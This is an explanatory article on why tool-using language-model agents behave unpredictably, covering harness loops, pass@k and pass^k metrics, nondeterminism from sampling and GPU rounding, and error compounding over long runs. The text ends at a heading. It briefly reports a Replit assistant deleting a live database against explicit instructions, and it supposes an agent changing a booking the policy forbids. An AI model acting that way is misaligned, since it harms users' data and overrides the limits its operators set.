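# Predictability and evaluation of language-model agents that use tools

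## What a tool-using agent is and what predicting it means

A tool-using agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. This program is called the harness, though many authors say "scaffold". The model writes a request for an action, such as searching a database or running a command. The harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit. Examples include coding assistants that edit and test software and customer-service agents that handle bookings.

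An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, or succeed both times by different routes and at very different costs. Most published scores are averages over many tasks and do not show this variation, so a user who knows that an agent succeeds 60% of the time still knows little about what it will do with the next request.

### Tokens, context and tool calls

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Even then, hosted models do not reliably produce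 the same output from the same input. An early token can strongly affect the rest of the output, because the model computes every later probability from a sequence that includes it.

A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles this context from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the user's computer, and the user's request. The server keeps no record of the conversation for Codex, so the harness resends the whole history with every call, and each new prompt is the old one with something added at the end. The context window limits the total number of input and output tokens in a single call. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

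To use a tool, the model writes a structured block that names the tool and gives its arguments. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model writes a call to a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the context, so the model can read the file the next time the harness calls it. The model only produces text, so any effect on the user's machine comes from the harness.

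### One run, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline, and the paper includes several complete runs. In one, GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, books a flight for a customer played by a second language model. The customer has private instructions to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 in the morning, with three bags and no insurance, and to pay with two travel certificates if possible. It must also volunteer no information. The run takes eleven calls to the agent's model.

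In calls 1 and 2, the model receives the airline's policy, descriptions of 13 tools and the customer's messages so far. It outputs a request for the user ID in call 1 and for the date, cabin, passengers and insurance in call 2. Neither output contains a tool call, so the harness passes both to the customer.

By call 3 the context includes the ID, and the model writes a call to `get_user_details`. The harness looks up the customer's record and appends it to the context. The record lists a gold membership, two credit cards, and two certificates worth $100 and $250. In call 4 the model writes a search for direct flights from JFK airport to Seattle. The search returns two, which leave at 1 and 6 a.m. The model presents the results in call 5, and the customer finds both flights too early.

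In call 6 the model searches for flights with one stop, and the harness appends four itineraries. In call 7 the model omits the two that leave at 7 in the morning and offers the two evening ones. The customer picks the cheaper one, at $255. In call 8 the model lists the booking details and asks about payment. The customer wants to use both certificates, but the policy at the top of the context allows only one per reservation, so in call 9 the model proposes using the $250 certificate and putting the other $5 on a card. After the customer agrees, the model writes call 10, the only tool call that changes anything. It is `book_reservation`, with the flights, passenger, payments and bags as arguments. The harness executes it, and in call 11 the model writes a message confirming the booking.

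The run succeeded, but it could easily have gone differently at at least two points. The customer said "New York" and the model wrote JFK, although the airline's data also include LaGuardia. The customer also never said how many bags they had, and the model never asked. It listed the three free bags that a gold member gets in economy, the customer approved the list, and the model entered 3 in the booking. The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database with the single correct one, so a run that entered 0 there would have failed even if every other step had been identical.

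A request to change a booking leaves even more to the model. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights and includes a warning that the booking software does not check this rule. Suppose the customer asks to move such a flight. The model calls `get_reservation_details`, and the result shows the cabin class. If the model then writes a refusal and offers, where the rules permit, to cancel and rebook, it has followed the policy. If it writes a call to `update_reservation_flights` instead, the change goes through. The policy text in the context is the only safeguard against this. When Yao and colleagues removed that text, GPT-4o's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

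### The loop

Stripped of detail, the loop looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + request   # program
repeat:
    output = model(context)                            # MODEL
    context = context + output                         # program
    if output has no tool call:                        # program
        deliver output to the user and stop
    result = execute(tool call in output)              # program
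    context = context + result                         # program
    if a budget is used up: stop                       # program
```

In a conversation like the airline one, the customer's reply restarts the loop with a longer context.

The model acts in only one line of the loop, where it chooses which tool to use, with which arguments, and whether to continue. An output without a tool call ends the loop. The program fixes everything else, including what the model reads and when to cut off a long run. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a loop of this type to put questions about batches of factory welds to six models. A run ended when the model wrote a line marked as the answer, or after 40 turns or 60 tool calls. The tools were fixed and the correct answers came from the same tools, so any error had to come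 from how the agent used them. The models' scores ranged from 39% to 100%. When the researchers traced 15 failures call by call, they found agents that had skipped some of the welds, or had loaded them all and then named the first on the list.

### Outcome, path, cost and severity

Predicting what an agent will do can mean several things, and an agent may be easy to predict in one respect and hard in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures these aspects of predictability separately.

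The outcome is whether the run reaches its goal, which must be judged by the state of the environment when the run ends. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

An agent's path is its sequence of actions, which can vary even when the outcome does not. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models on 200 questions that require looking things up and found between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs of the same question. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found much of the variation in the arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool. Agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (a score of 0.87) but filled in the arguments less consistently (0.69). Yagubyan found no significant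 link between varying arguments and wrong results and calls the variation benign. That cannot be true of every task, since wrong arguments and wrong information given to the customer made up 55% of the 36 GPT-4o failures that Yao and colleagues sorted in the simulated shop. The effect probably depends on what the argument does, since differently worded searches often find the same page, while a different bag count changes the booking.

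The path also matters apart from the outcome. An agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy, but it still gets full marks on τ-bench if the final state of the database is correct.

Cost covers tokens, money and time. Rabanser and colleagues describe a made-up data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical one. A budget for such an agent would be nearly useless. Long runs are expensive because the harness resends the history at every step, and the same text is billed each time. In Yao and colleagues' shop, running the agent cost 38 cents per task, about 96% of it for input text.

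Severity is how much harm a failure does. A pass-or-fail score doesn't measure it, since getting a bag count wrong and cancelling someone's trip both score zero. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to grade the severity of each rule violation as low, medium or high. They leave these grades out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare disaster. They have in mind failures like the one in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

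### Repeatability and foreseeability

An agent is repeatable if it does the same thing when rerun. Its behavior is foreseeable if someone can tell beforehand what it will do. People use "predictable" for both, but an agent can have either property without the other.

An agent that fails a certain task every time is perfectly repeatable. Someone who has watched it fail can predict the next failure, but someone who is new to the task may not be able to. If an agent instead succeeds on each run with probability 0.6, independently of the other runs, its average is easy to forecast, but the outcome of the next run is not. About 60 of 100 runs will succeed, give or take five or so. A forecaster who says "60%" before every run is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the actual success rate, but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same before successes and failures.

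Rabanser and colleagues use a comparison of this kind to argue that accuracy alone is too little to go on. If an agent with 60% accuracy always solves the same tasks, its owner can find out which ones they are and keep the rest away from it. If it solves any task six times in ten, there is nothing to route around. (Their own term "predictability" is narrower than foreseeability. It covers only how well the agent's stated confidence tracks its results, whereas a forecaster might also use the type of task or the agent's past record.)

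Three standard measures bring out the difference. The first, pass@1, is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. With several attempts at each task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try several patches and keep the one that works. The probability that all k runs succeed is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for jobs like customer service, where every customer with the same request should get the same treatment. For the two imaginary agents just described, with five runs per task:

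| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 60% of tasks every time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Solves any task with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Real agents fall between the fixed type and the coin-flipping type. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test on aircraft emergency procedures, ran 12 models three times on each of 73 tasks, and in 30.6% of the model-task pairs the three runs included both a success and a failure. Two of the models had almost the same average success, 0.589 and 0.594, but their pass^3 was 0.507 and 0.425. If each model had had the same chance of success on every task, both pass^3 figures would have been about 0.21, so these agents were closer to the fixed type, and the one with the slightly lower average was more repeatable. GPT-4o had an average success of about 61% on the τ-bench shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. GPT-4o dates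 from 2024, but Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found that agents able to solve a task still often did not solve it every time.

### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in this research. τ-bench consists of 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks like the one above, in which the agent must satisfy a simulated customer while obeying a written policy. *GAIA* (2023) has 466 questions, at three levels of difficulty, that require web browsing, reading files and other tools. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 as 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code or training a model, each in its own sealed environment with automatic tests of the result. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent must fix 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and its fixes are scored with tests it never sees. OpenAI,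 which published the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the main reasons as faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training.

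## Where differences between identical runs come from

If two runs of one agent on the same task diverge, something differed between them, even if nobody changed anything on purpose. The most familiar cause is random token sampling. With random sampling turned off, runs can still diverge because of differences in the server's arithmetic or in anything the agent's tools interact with.

### Sampling

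For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score called a logit. The serving software divides the logits z by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + ... + exp(z_n / T)]
```

In the airline run described earlier, the model had to turn "New York" into an airport code. Suppose that only three codes were plausible, that each was a single token, and that the logits were 2 for JFK, 1 for LaGuardia (LGA) and 0 for Newark (EWR). The formula then gives these probabilities:

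| Temperature | JFK | LGA | EWR | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, where the software instead takes the likeliest token, a method called greedy decoding. At temperature 1, two runs would search different airports about half the time. Most draws favor one token much more strongly than this one does, but a long run contains thousands of draws.

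The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Fixing the seed should therefore make sampling repeatable at any temperature, if the probabilities are the same each time.

Users can't set the temperature for many current models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) requested temperature 0 for every model it tested, but the endpoints for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the parameter, so both ran at their providers' defaults. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. DeepSeek's reasoning model also ignores it, according to the company's documentation. When *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) sent that model the same prompt twice with the temperature set to 0, both answers were correct but the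 derivations differed.

### Rounding and server load

Where setting the temperature to 0 works, it removes the random draw, but hosted models still vary between identical runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *GYROval* (2026), "results will not be fully deterministic" at temperature 0. Rounding is the first part of the explanation.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 3, 3 and 3. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1003 and rounds to 1000. The same thing happens with each remaining 3, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 1000 and the second gives 6. Their sum, 1006, rounds to 1010, while the exact answer is 1009. Real machines keep more digits, but the order of addition affects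 their results in the same way.

A model's calculations consist largely of sums like this with many more terms. The programs that carry them out on a graphics processor (GPU) are called kernels. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to show how other people's requests can affect the order of addition. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the GPU. If a batch holds only one request, keeping the whole sum on one processor would leave the others idle, so the kernel splits it between two processors and computes (a+b)+(c+d). With four requests in the batch, there is enough work to keep the processors busy without splitting, so each one computes whole sums in the order a+b+c+d. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one. Requests also join and leave the batch between one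 token and the next, so the order can change in the middle of an answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argued that this dependence on batch size is the main reason hosted models vary at temperature 0. It argued against a popular explanation, which it called "concurrency + floating point", that a GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order and the hardware adds their results as they arrive. Some GPU operations, called atomic adds, do work that way, but generating text typically involves none of them because kernel designers have found ways to avoid them with little loss of performance. The lab also multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time, although the GPU was using both concurrency and floating-point numbers.

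If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs. An individual user still sees variation because other users' requests keep changing, which changes the batch size.

The lab's premise about kernels has exceptions. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports an experiment on Nvidia's GH200 hardware in which an immediate rerun matched the original at only 30% of positions. The cause was one attention kernel in an Nvidia library (attention is the operation that combines information from earlier tokens). Disabling that kernel raised the match to 100%. Batch size is probably the most common cause of variation, but a developer who sees variation on an otherwise idle machine has reason to suspect a kernel.

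Agents have another source of variation because the harness resends the history at every step. Servers cache intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that a server that reads 100 tokens and then generates 50 groups its sums differently from one that reads all 150 at once. An agent's next action could therefore depend on whether its earlier text is still in the cache.

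### How much the output changes

Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The responses included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences arose later in the responses.

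Rounding errors are tiny, so they change a token only when the two leading candidates are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, a NeurIPS paper by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token changes, every later token can differ.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They did this in three number formats. BF16, a common choice for running models, keeps two or three significant decimal digits, FP16 about three, and FP32 about seven. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

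| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The phrase "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract understates the largest spread in scores. The standard deviation was 9.15 points over 12 scores, so the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart. But a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and on a set of 500 mathematics problems the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. The length of its AIME answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem, so rounding can also affect the cost of a run.

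(The sentence that Thinking Machines Lab quotes as an example of the "concurrency + floating point" explanation comes from this paper. The measurements don't depend on it, since Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and batch size deliberately.)

Average accuracy can stay stable even when many individual answers change. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, and changed nothing else. The text differed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. These differences hardly matter for comparing two models, but the result on a particular task may depend on server load.

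How much a hosted model varies also depends on what the prompt asks for. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports requesting the same program 50 times at temperature 0 for each of three prompt layouts. The hosted model Mistral Medium produced between 42 and 50 distinct files per layout, whereas a model running locally produced one or two. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had hosted models rank ten candidate solutions and sent the same requests again the next day. Agreement between the two days was 0.78, below the 0.99 they had required in advance. The candidates were nearly indistinguishable and one changed token could alter the whole ranking, so this was a hard case. Across four providers, median agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

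Rounding also affects runs at temperatures above 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities across batches and found sizable shifts for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller ones near 0 or 1. In ordinary sampling, the random draw probably causes far more variation than these shifts, as the airport example suggests. The shifts matter more to someone who relies on a fixed seed, since a small shift can make the same draw select a different token.

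### Deterministic serving and its cost

One remedy is to make every kernel add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three operations in which order matters. In attention, for example, a kernel normally splits a 1,000-token history evenly into as many pieces as it takes to keep the processors busy. The lab's kernel always uses pieces of 256 tokens, with the remaining 232 in a last piece. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

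The deterministic kernels were slower. Matrix multiplication lost about 20% of its speed compared with Nvidia's standard library. In a whole-server test, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 with the first deterministic version, and 42 after an improvement to its attention kernel.

Both of the main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have a deterministic mode. A single setting turns on vLLM's mode, which also makes seeded sampling repeatable at temperatures such as 0.7. *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's official guide, still describes the feature as beta and lists the models on which the developers have tested it. It warns of slower performance but gives no figure. Xin and colleagues found that vLLM's mode took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long per token as standard serving, and SGLang's took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long. The highest figures come from servers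 whose queues kept growing.

Several newer methods try to avoid most of this cost:

- LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed and then checks them. As Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, explain, the server recomputes recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. It releases the tokens that match and redoes the rest. Users can ask for determinism request by request. When one request in 11 needed it, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the whole server's output by 56%, and LLM-42 cut it by about 2%.
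- CoRun keeps the standard kernels and controls what they receive. It processes each new prompt alone, then pads every later batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256. Zhao and colleagues report 15% to 324% more output than with vLLM's deterministic mode. The method suits large evaluations better than quiet servers, where most of the 256 places hold padding.
- Detent addresses a gap in the original remedy. Servers choose among several kernels according to the batch, and two kernels that are each batch-invariant can still round the same sum differently. Detent fixes the few values on which that choice depends. Xin and colleagues report 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token.

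The most efficient method depends on the model and the traffic. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of its tokens on a small conventional model but 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a rounding difference can switch a token to another sub-network, after which the two calculations are no longer close. When every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was slower than vLLM's own deterministic mode.

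Large companies can evidently run models deterministically if they design for it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use, "with minimal performance overhead". Customers of commercial services mostly can't get determinism, though, and *GYROval* states that hosted endpoints don't guarantee it.

CoRun's guarantee is also limited to one model on one type of hardware, with the same software, number format and division of work among GPUs. Moving to another GPU can change the output, because the standard libraries select different kernels for it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents kernels that gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia hardware, but only for the model's linear layers. Determinism may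 fail even on a single server. Zhu and Zhang ran a model themselves on batch-invariant kernels and found that heavy load raised disagreement 8.4-fold, back to about the level of the hosted services. One possible reason is the choice among kernels, which Detent fixes. Operators who depend on determinism would do well to test it under realistic load.

### Changes outside the model

Even a perfectly deterministic model returns the same output only for the same input, and most of an agent's input comes from elsewhere.

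The service behind a model's name can change. Zhu and Zhang note that providers may alter a deployment without renaming it, and that users can't tell from the information returned with each answer. Such updates can't explain much of the variation in their own data, since answers repeated on the same day agreed about as well (0.805) as answers a day apart (0.800). The risk is greater over months. OpenRouter ignored one way of setting the reasoning effort for recent Claude models until June 22, 2026, when it began passing the setting on. A harness that had already been sending "high" this way could then get different behavior without any change to its own code. Other changes are easier to notice. During the preparation of *Specification Before Generation* (2026), a comparison of five models, one provider replaced its flagship model on the day of the test, and a host withdrew another model.

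Tools return different results at different times. Between two runs of a GAIA question, a web page may change or a search engine may reorder its results. Files and databases change too, especially if several runs share them. For example, one run may book the last seat when another was about to offer it.

Timing can make runs differ even when the data stay the same. Suppose a harness stops any command after 60 seconds, and a project's tests take 55 seconds on an idle machine but 65 when other processes are using the processor. In the first case the model reads the test results. In the second it reads an error message and may start looking for a fault that doesn't exist. If an agent starts two commands at once, they may finish in either order, so a harness that appends results as they arrive can build different contexts in different runs. Calls to the model can also fail. *Specification Before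 Generation* allowed up to seven attempts per request, at least 20 seconds apart, when a provider's server was busy or faulty. A harness that gave up before the server recovered would end with a failed run.

Simulated users like τ-bench's add a second source of sampling, so the agent may receive different replies to the same question. If the customer in the airline run had asked about bags before picking a flight, the rest of the conversation would have been different even if the agent's own model were deterministic.

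The system clock is an easily overlooked source of differences between runs. The standard template for Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, inserts the current date into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed this when they compared GPUs in tests that ran past midnight. Up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs in comparisons that otherwise showed no differences, which looked like a hardware problem until they held the date constant.

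### What determinism would not give

A deterministic server would have reproduced each day's outputs exactly, but the two days would still have differed, because determinism guarantees the same output only for identical inputs. For example, an agent might search JFK every time a customer writes "New York" and LaGuardia every time one writes "NYC". It would pass any test that repeats the same request, but customers who wanted the same thing would get different treatment. To detect this, a tester has to reword the request as well as repeat it.

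Greedy decoding can also hide how uncertain a choice was. In the airport example, the model gives a third of the probability to airports other than JFK, but at temperature 0 every run picks JFK. Someone who saw only those runs might think the model would reliably pick JFK, when a slightly different request could lead it to pick another airport.

Identical output is also unnecessary for many purposes. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose asking which differences affect the next stage of the work. Two patches with different code may both satisfy the requirement and behave alike in every way that matters to the project. Elsewhere, a small deviation may change which tool the agent calls and so change the state of a database. Mandl et al. would therefore let the agent vary while it works and check the result against fixed conditions before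 it takes effect. Such a check can stop a wrong booking even if the agent makes the same mistake every time, whereas a deterministic server would only repeat the mistake.

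## How small differences and errors grow during a run

In an agent, a changed token can affect later actions as well as the wording of an answer. A slightly different thought can lead to a different command, which returns a different result, and the harness adds that result to the context of every later step. Two runs that diverge this way then work from different information. Both may still succeed, since a problem often has several good solutions, but nothing in the loop makes them converge again.

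*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes how two runs of Qwen3-32B diverged at temperature 0. The task, from SWE-bench Verified, was to add a method to `Paginator`, a class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first command in one run searched a single file, whose path the model had assumed, while the first command in the other searched the whole directory. In the run with the narrow search, the model found the right file but inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the run with the wider search, the model looked at more of the code and solved the task.

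The mistake that made the run fail came after token 94, when the model placed the new code in a file it had correctly identified, so the difference at token 94 may not have decided the outcome. To find out whether the early wording mattered, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each version and compare the success rates.

### The 60,000-run study

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs. They paired each of three open models with two harnesses: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They tested each pair at the model's recommended temperature and at 0, which made 12 setups, and ran each setup ten times on all 500 tasks. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs of the benchmark.

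| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

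Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who runs the old and new versions of an agent once each could easily mistake a chance difference of two or three points for an improvement.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) didn't reduce the spread for any of the six agents. With only ten runs per setup, the larger spreads in the table may be chance, but there is no sign of the stability people expect from this setting. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym.

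For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the positions were the 9th and 32nd tokens. All four points fall within about the first 1% of a run. Bjarnason and colleagues infer that longer runs amplify variance, which is plausible, but they didn't compare short runs with long ones. The first differing token also gives little evidence of what went wrong, because it may be only a synonym.

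Results on individual tasks varied far more than the benchmark averages. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which five runs include both a success and a failure, which is 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2. The averages hide most of this because lucky runs on some tasks offset unlucky runs on others. (The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst case. That number is actually the gain from pass@1 to pass@5 for Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym, so it understates the full range.)

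All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones would solve more of these tasks every time. The percentages therefore don't apply to current agents, but the mechanism should, particularly on tasks they solve only sometimes.

### Errors over many steps

An error, unlike a mere difference between runs, is a step that will make the run fail unless the agent repairs it. The simplest model of how errors add up assumes that each step is correct with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that any error makes the run fail. The chance of completing n steps without an error is then p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 37%.

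Raising p, the chance that each step succeeds, from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the number of steps an agent can complete half the time from 69 to 693. At 0.999, the chance of completing 100 steps is 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this compounding to argue that progress on short tests can look slow while the length of task a model can complete grows quickly.

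Real agents violate both assumptions. They recover from many errors, as when a coding agent mistypes a command, reads the error message and corrects it. Errors also cluster, because an agent that misunderstands a request will probably take many wrong steps, while one that understands it may take none. The table shows how much recovery and clustering matter for a run of 100 steps.

| Assumption | Chance of success |
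|---|---|
| Every step has a 1% chance of a fatal error | 37% |
| Every step has a 1% chance of an error, and the agent repairs four errors in five | 82% |
| Half of all runs have a 2% chance of a fatal error per step, and the other half have none | 57% |
| The chance of a fatal error rises evenly from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last | 13% |

If the average error rate stays at 1% per step but the errors cluster in half the runs, more runs succeed because fewer runs contain errors. So correlation between errors doesn't by itself make long tasks harder than the simple model predicts. Long tasks become harder than that if errors grow more likely as the run goes on, or if the agent gets worse at repairing them.

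### Reliability on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) looked for such a decline in *Beyond pass@1*. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, or longer. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, at temperature 0.7, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. With the standard harness, average success was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% and 50.5% on the next two groups, and 52.1% on the longest. The other harness let agents keep a notepad, which didn't help any of the models on long tasks.

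The decline depended heavily on the type of work. A score that gives credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Human time is probably a poor guide to an agent's workload here. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent four to eight tool calls, whereas software tasks of the same length take 15 to 25. Models also declined at different rates. GLM-4.5 Air fell from 94.9% on the shortest tasks, the highest score of any model, to 66.7% on the longest, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 92.9% to 79.8%.

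Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than the independent-step model predicts, and they attribute this to correlated errors. Most of their own results contradict the conclusion. They treat the 30-minute-to-2-hour tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, so the independent-step model predicts a success rate equal to the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. They cite Qwen3 30B, which scored 22% against a predicted 33%. But eight of the ten language models do better than the same formula predicts. Mistral Small 3.2, for instance, scored 63% against a predicted 30%. Clustered errors would in any case tend to raise success above the prediction, as in the 57% example.

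As further evidence of correlation, the paper reports that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. This difference could equally mean that long tasks start with harder subtasks.

Khanal and colleagues found that the strongest models had the largest increase in variance from shorter to longer tasks, and they call this a signature of capability. That interpretation looks doubtful because the variance of pass-or-fail results follows almost entirely from the average success rate. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones. These rates alone imply a 2.4-fold increase in variance, close to the reported 2.6-fold increase.

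The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs. The detector flags a sudden rise in the variety of tools an agent uses within five calls. It would miss an agent that repeats the same call forever, although the paper's definition of a meltdown includes such loops, and it might flag an agent that sensibly moves on to a new phase of work.

The ten models are weaker than the best current ones, and the researchers turned reasoning off for both Qwen3 models. The contrast between types of work is probably the most useful result for other agents, since it suggests that how long a task takes is a poor guide to its difficulty.

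### Errors that stay in the context

Errors could become more likely during a run because earlier errors remain in the context. To isolate this effect, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge that a long task required, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. The models became more likely to make a mistake when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and distinguish it from a general difficulty with long contexts. Larger models were no less susceptible, but reasoning before answering reduced the effect.

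One possible explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in keeping with what came before, and text with many mistakes tends to continue with more. A harness that resends the whole history would then keep showing the agent its earlier mistakes.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Carrying out a known plan is quite different from debugging, where an agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong and often where to look. An error in the context can help the agent recover in that case. The experiments date from 2025, and many leading models now reason before they act, so self-conditioning is probably weaker in current agents. Developers who see an agent repeat its mistakes could still try restarting it with a clean context.

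### METR's time horizons

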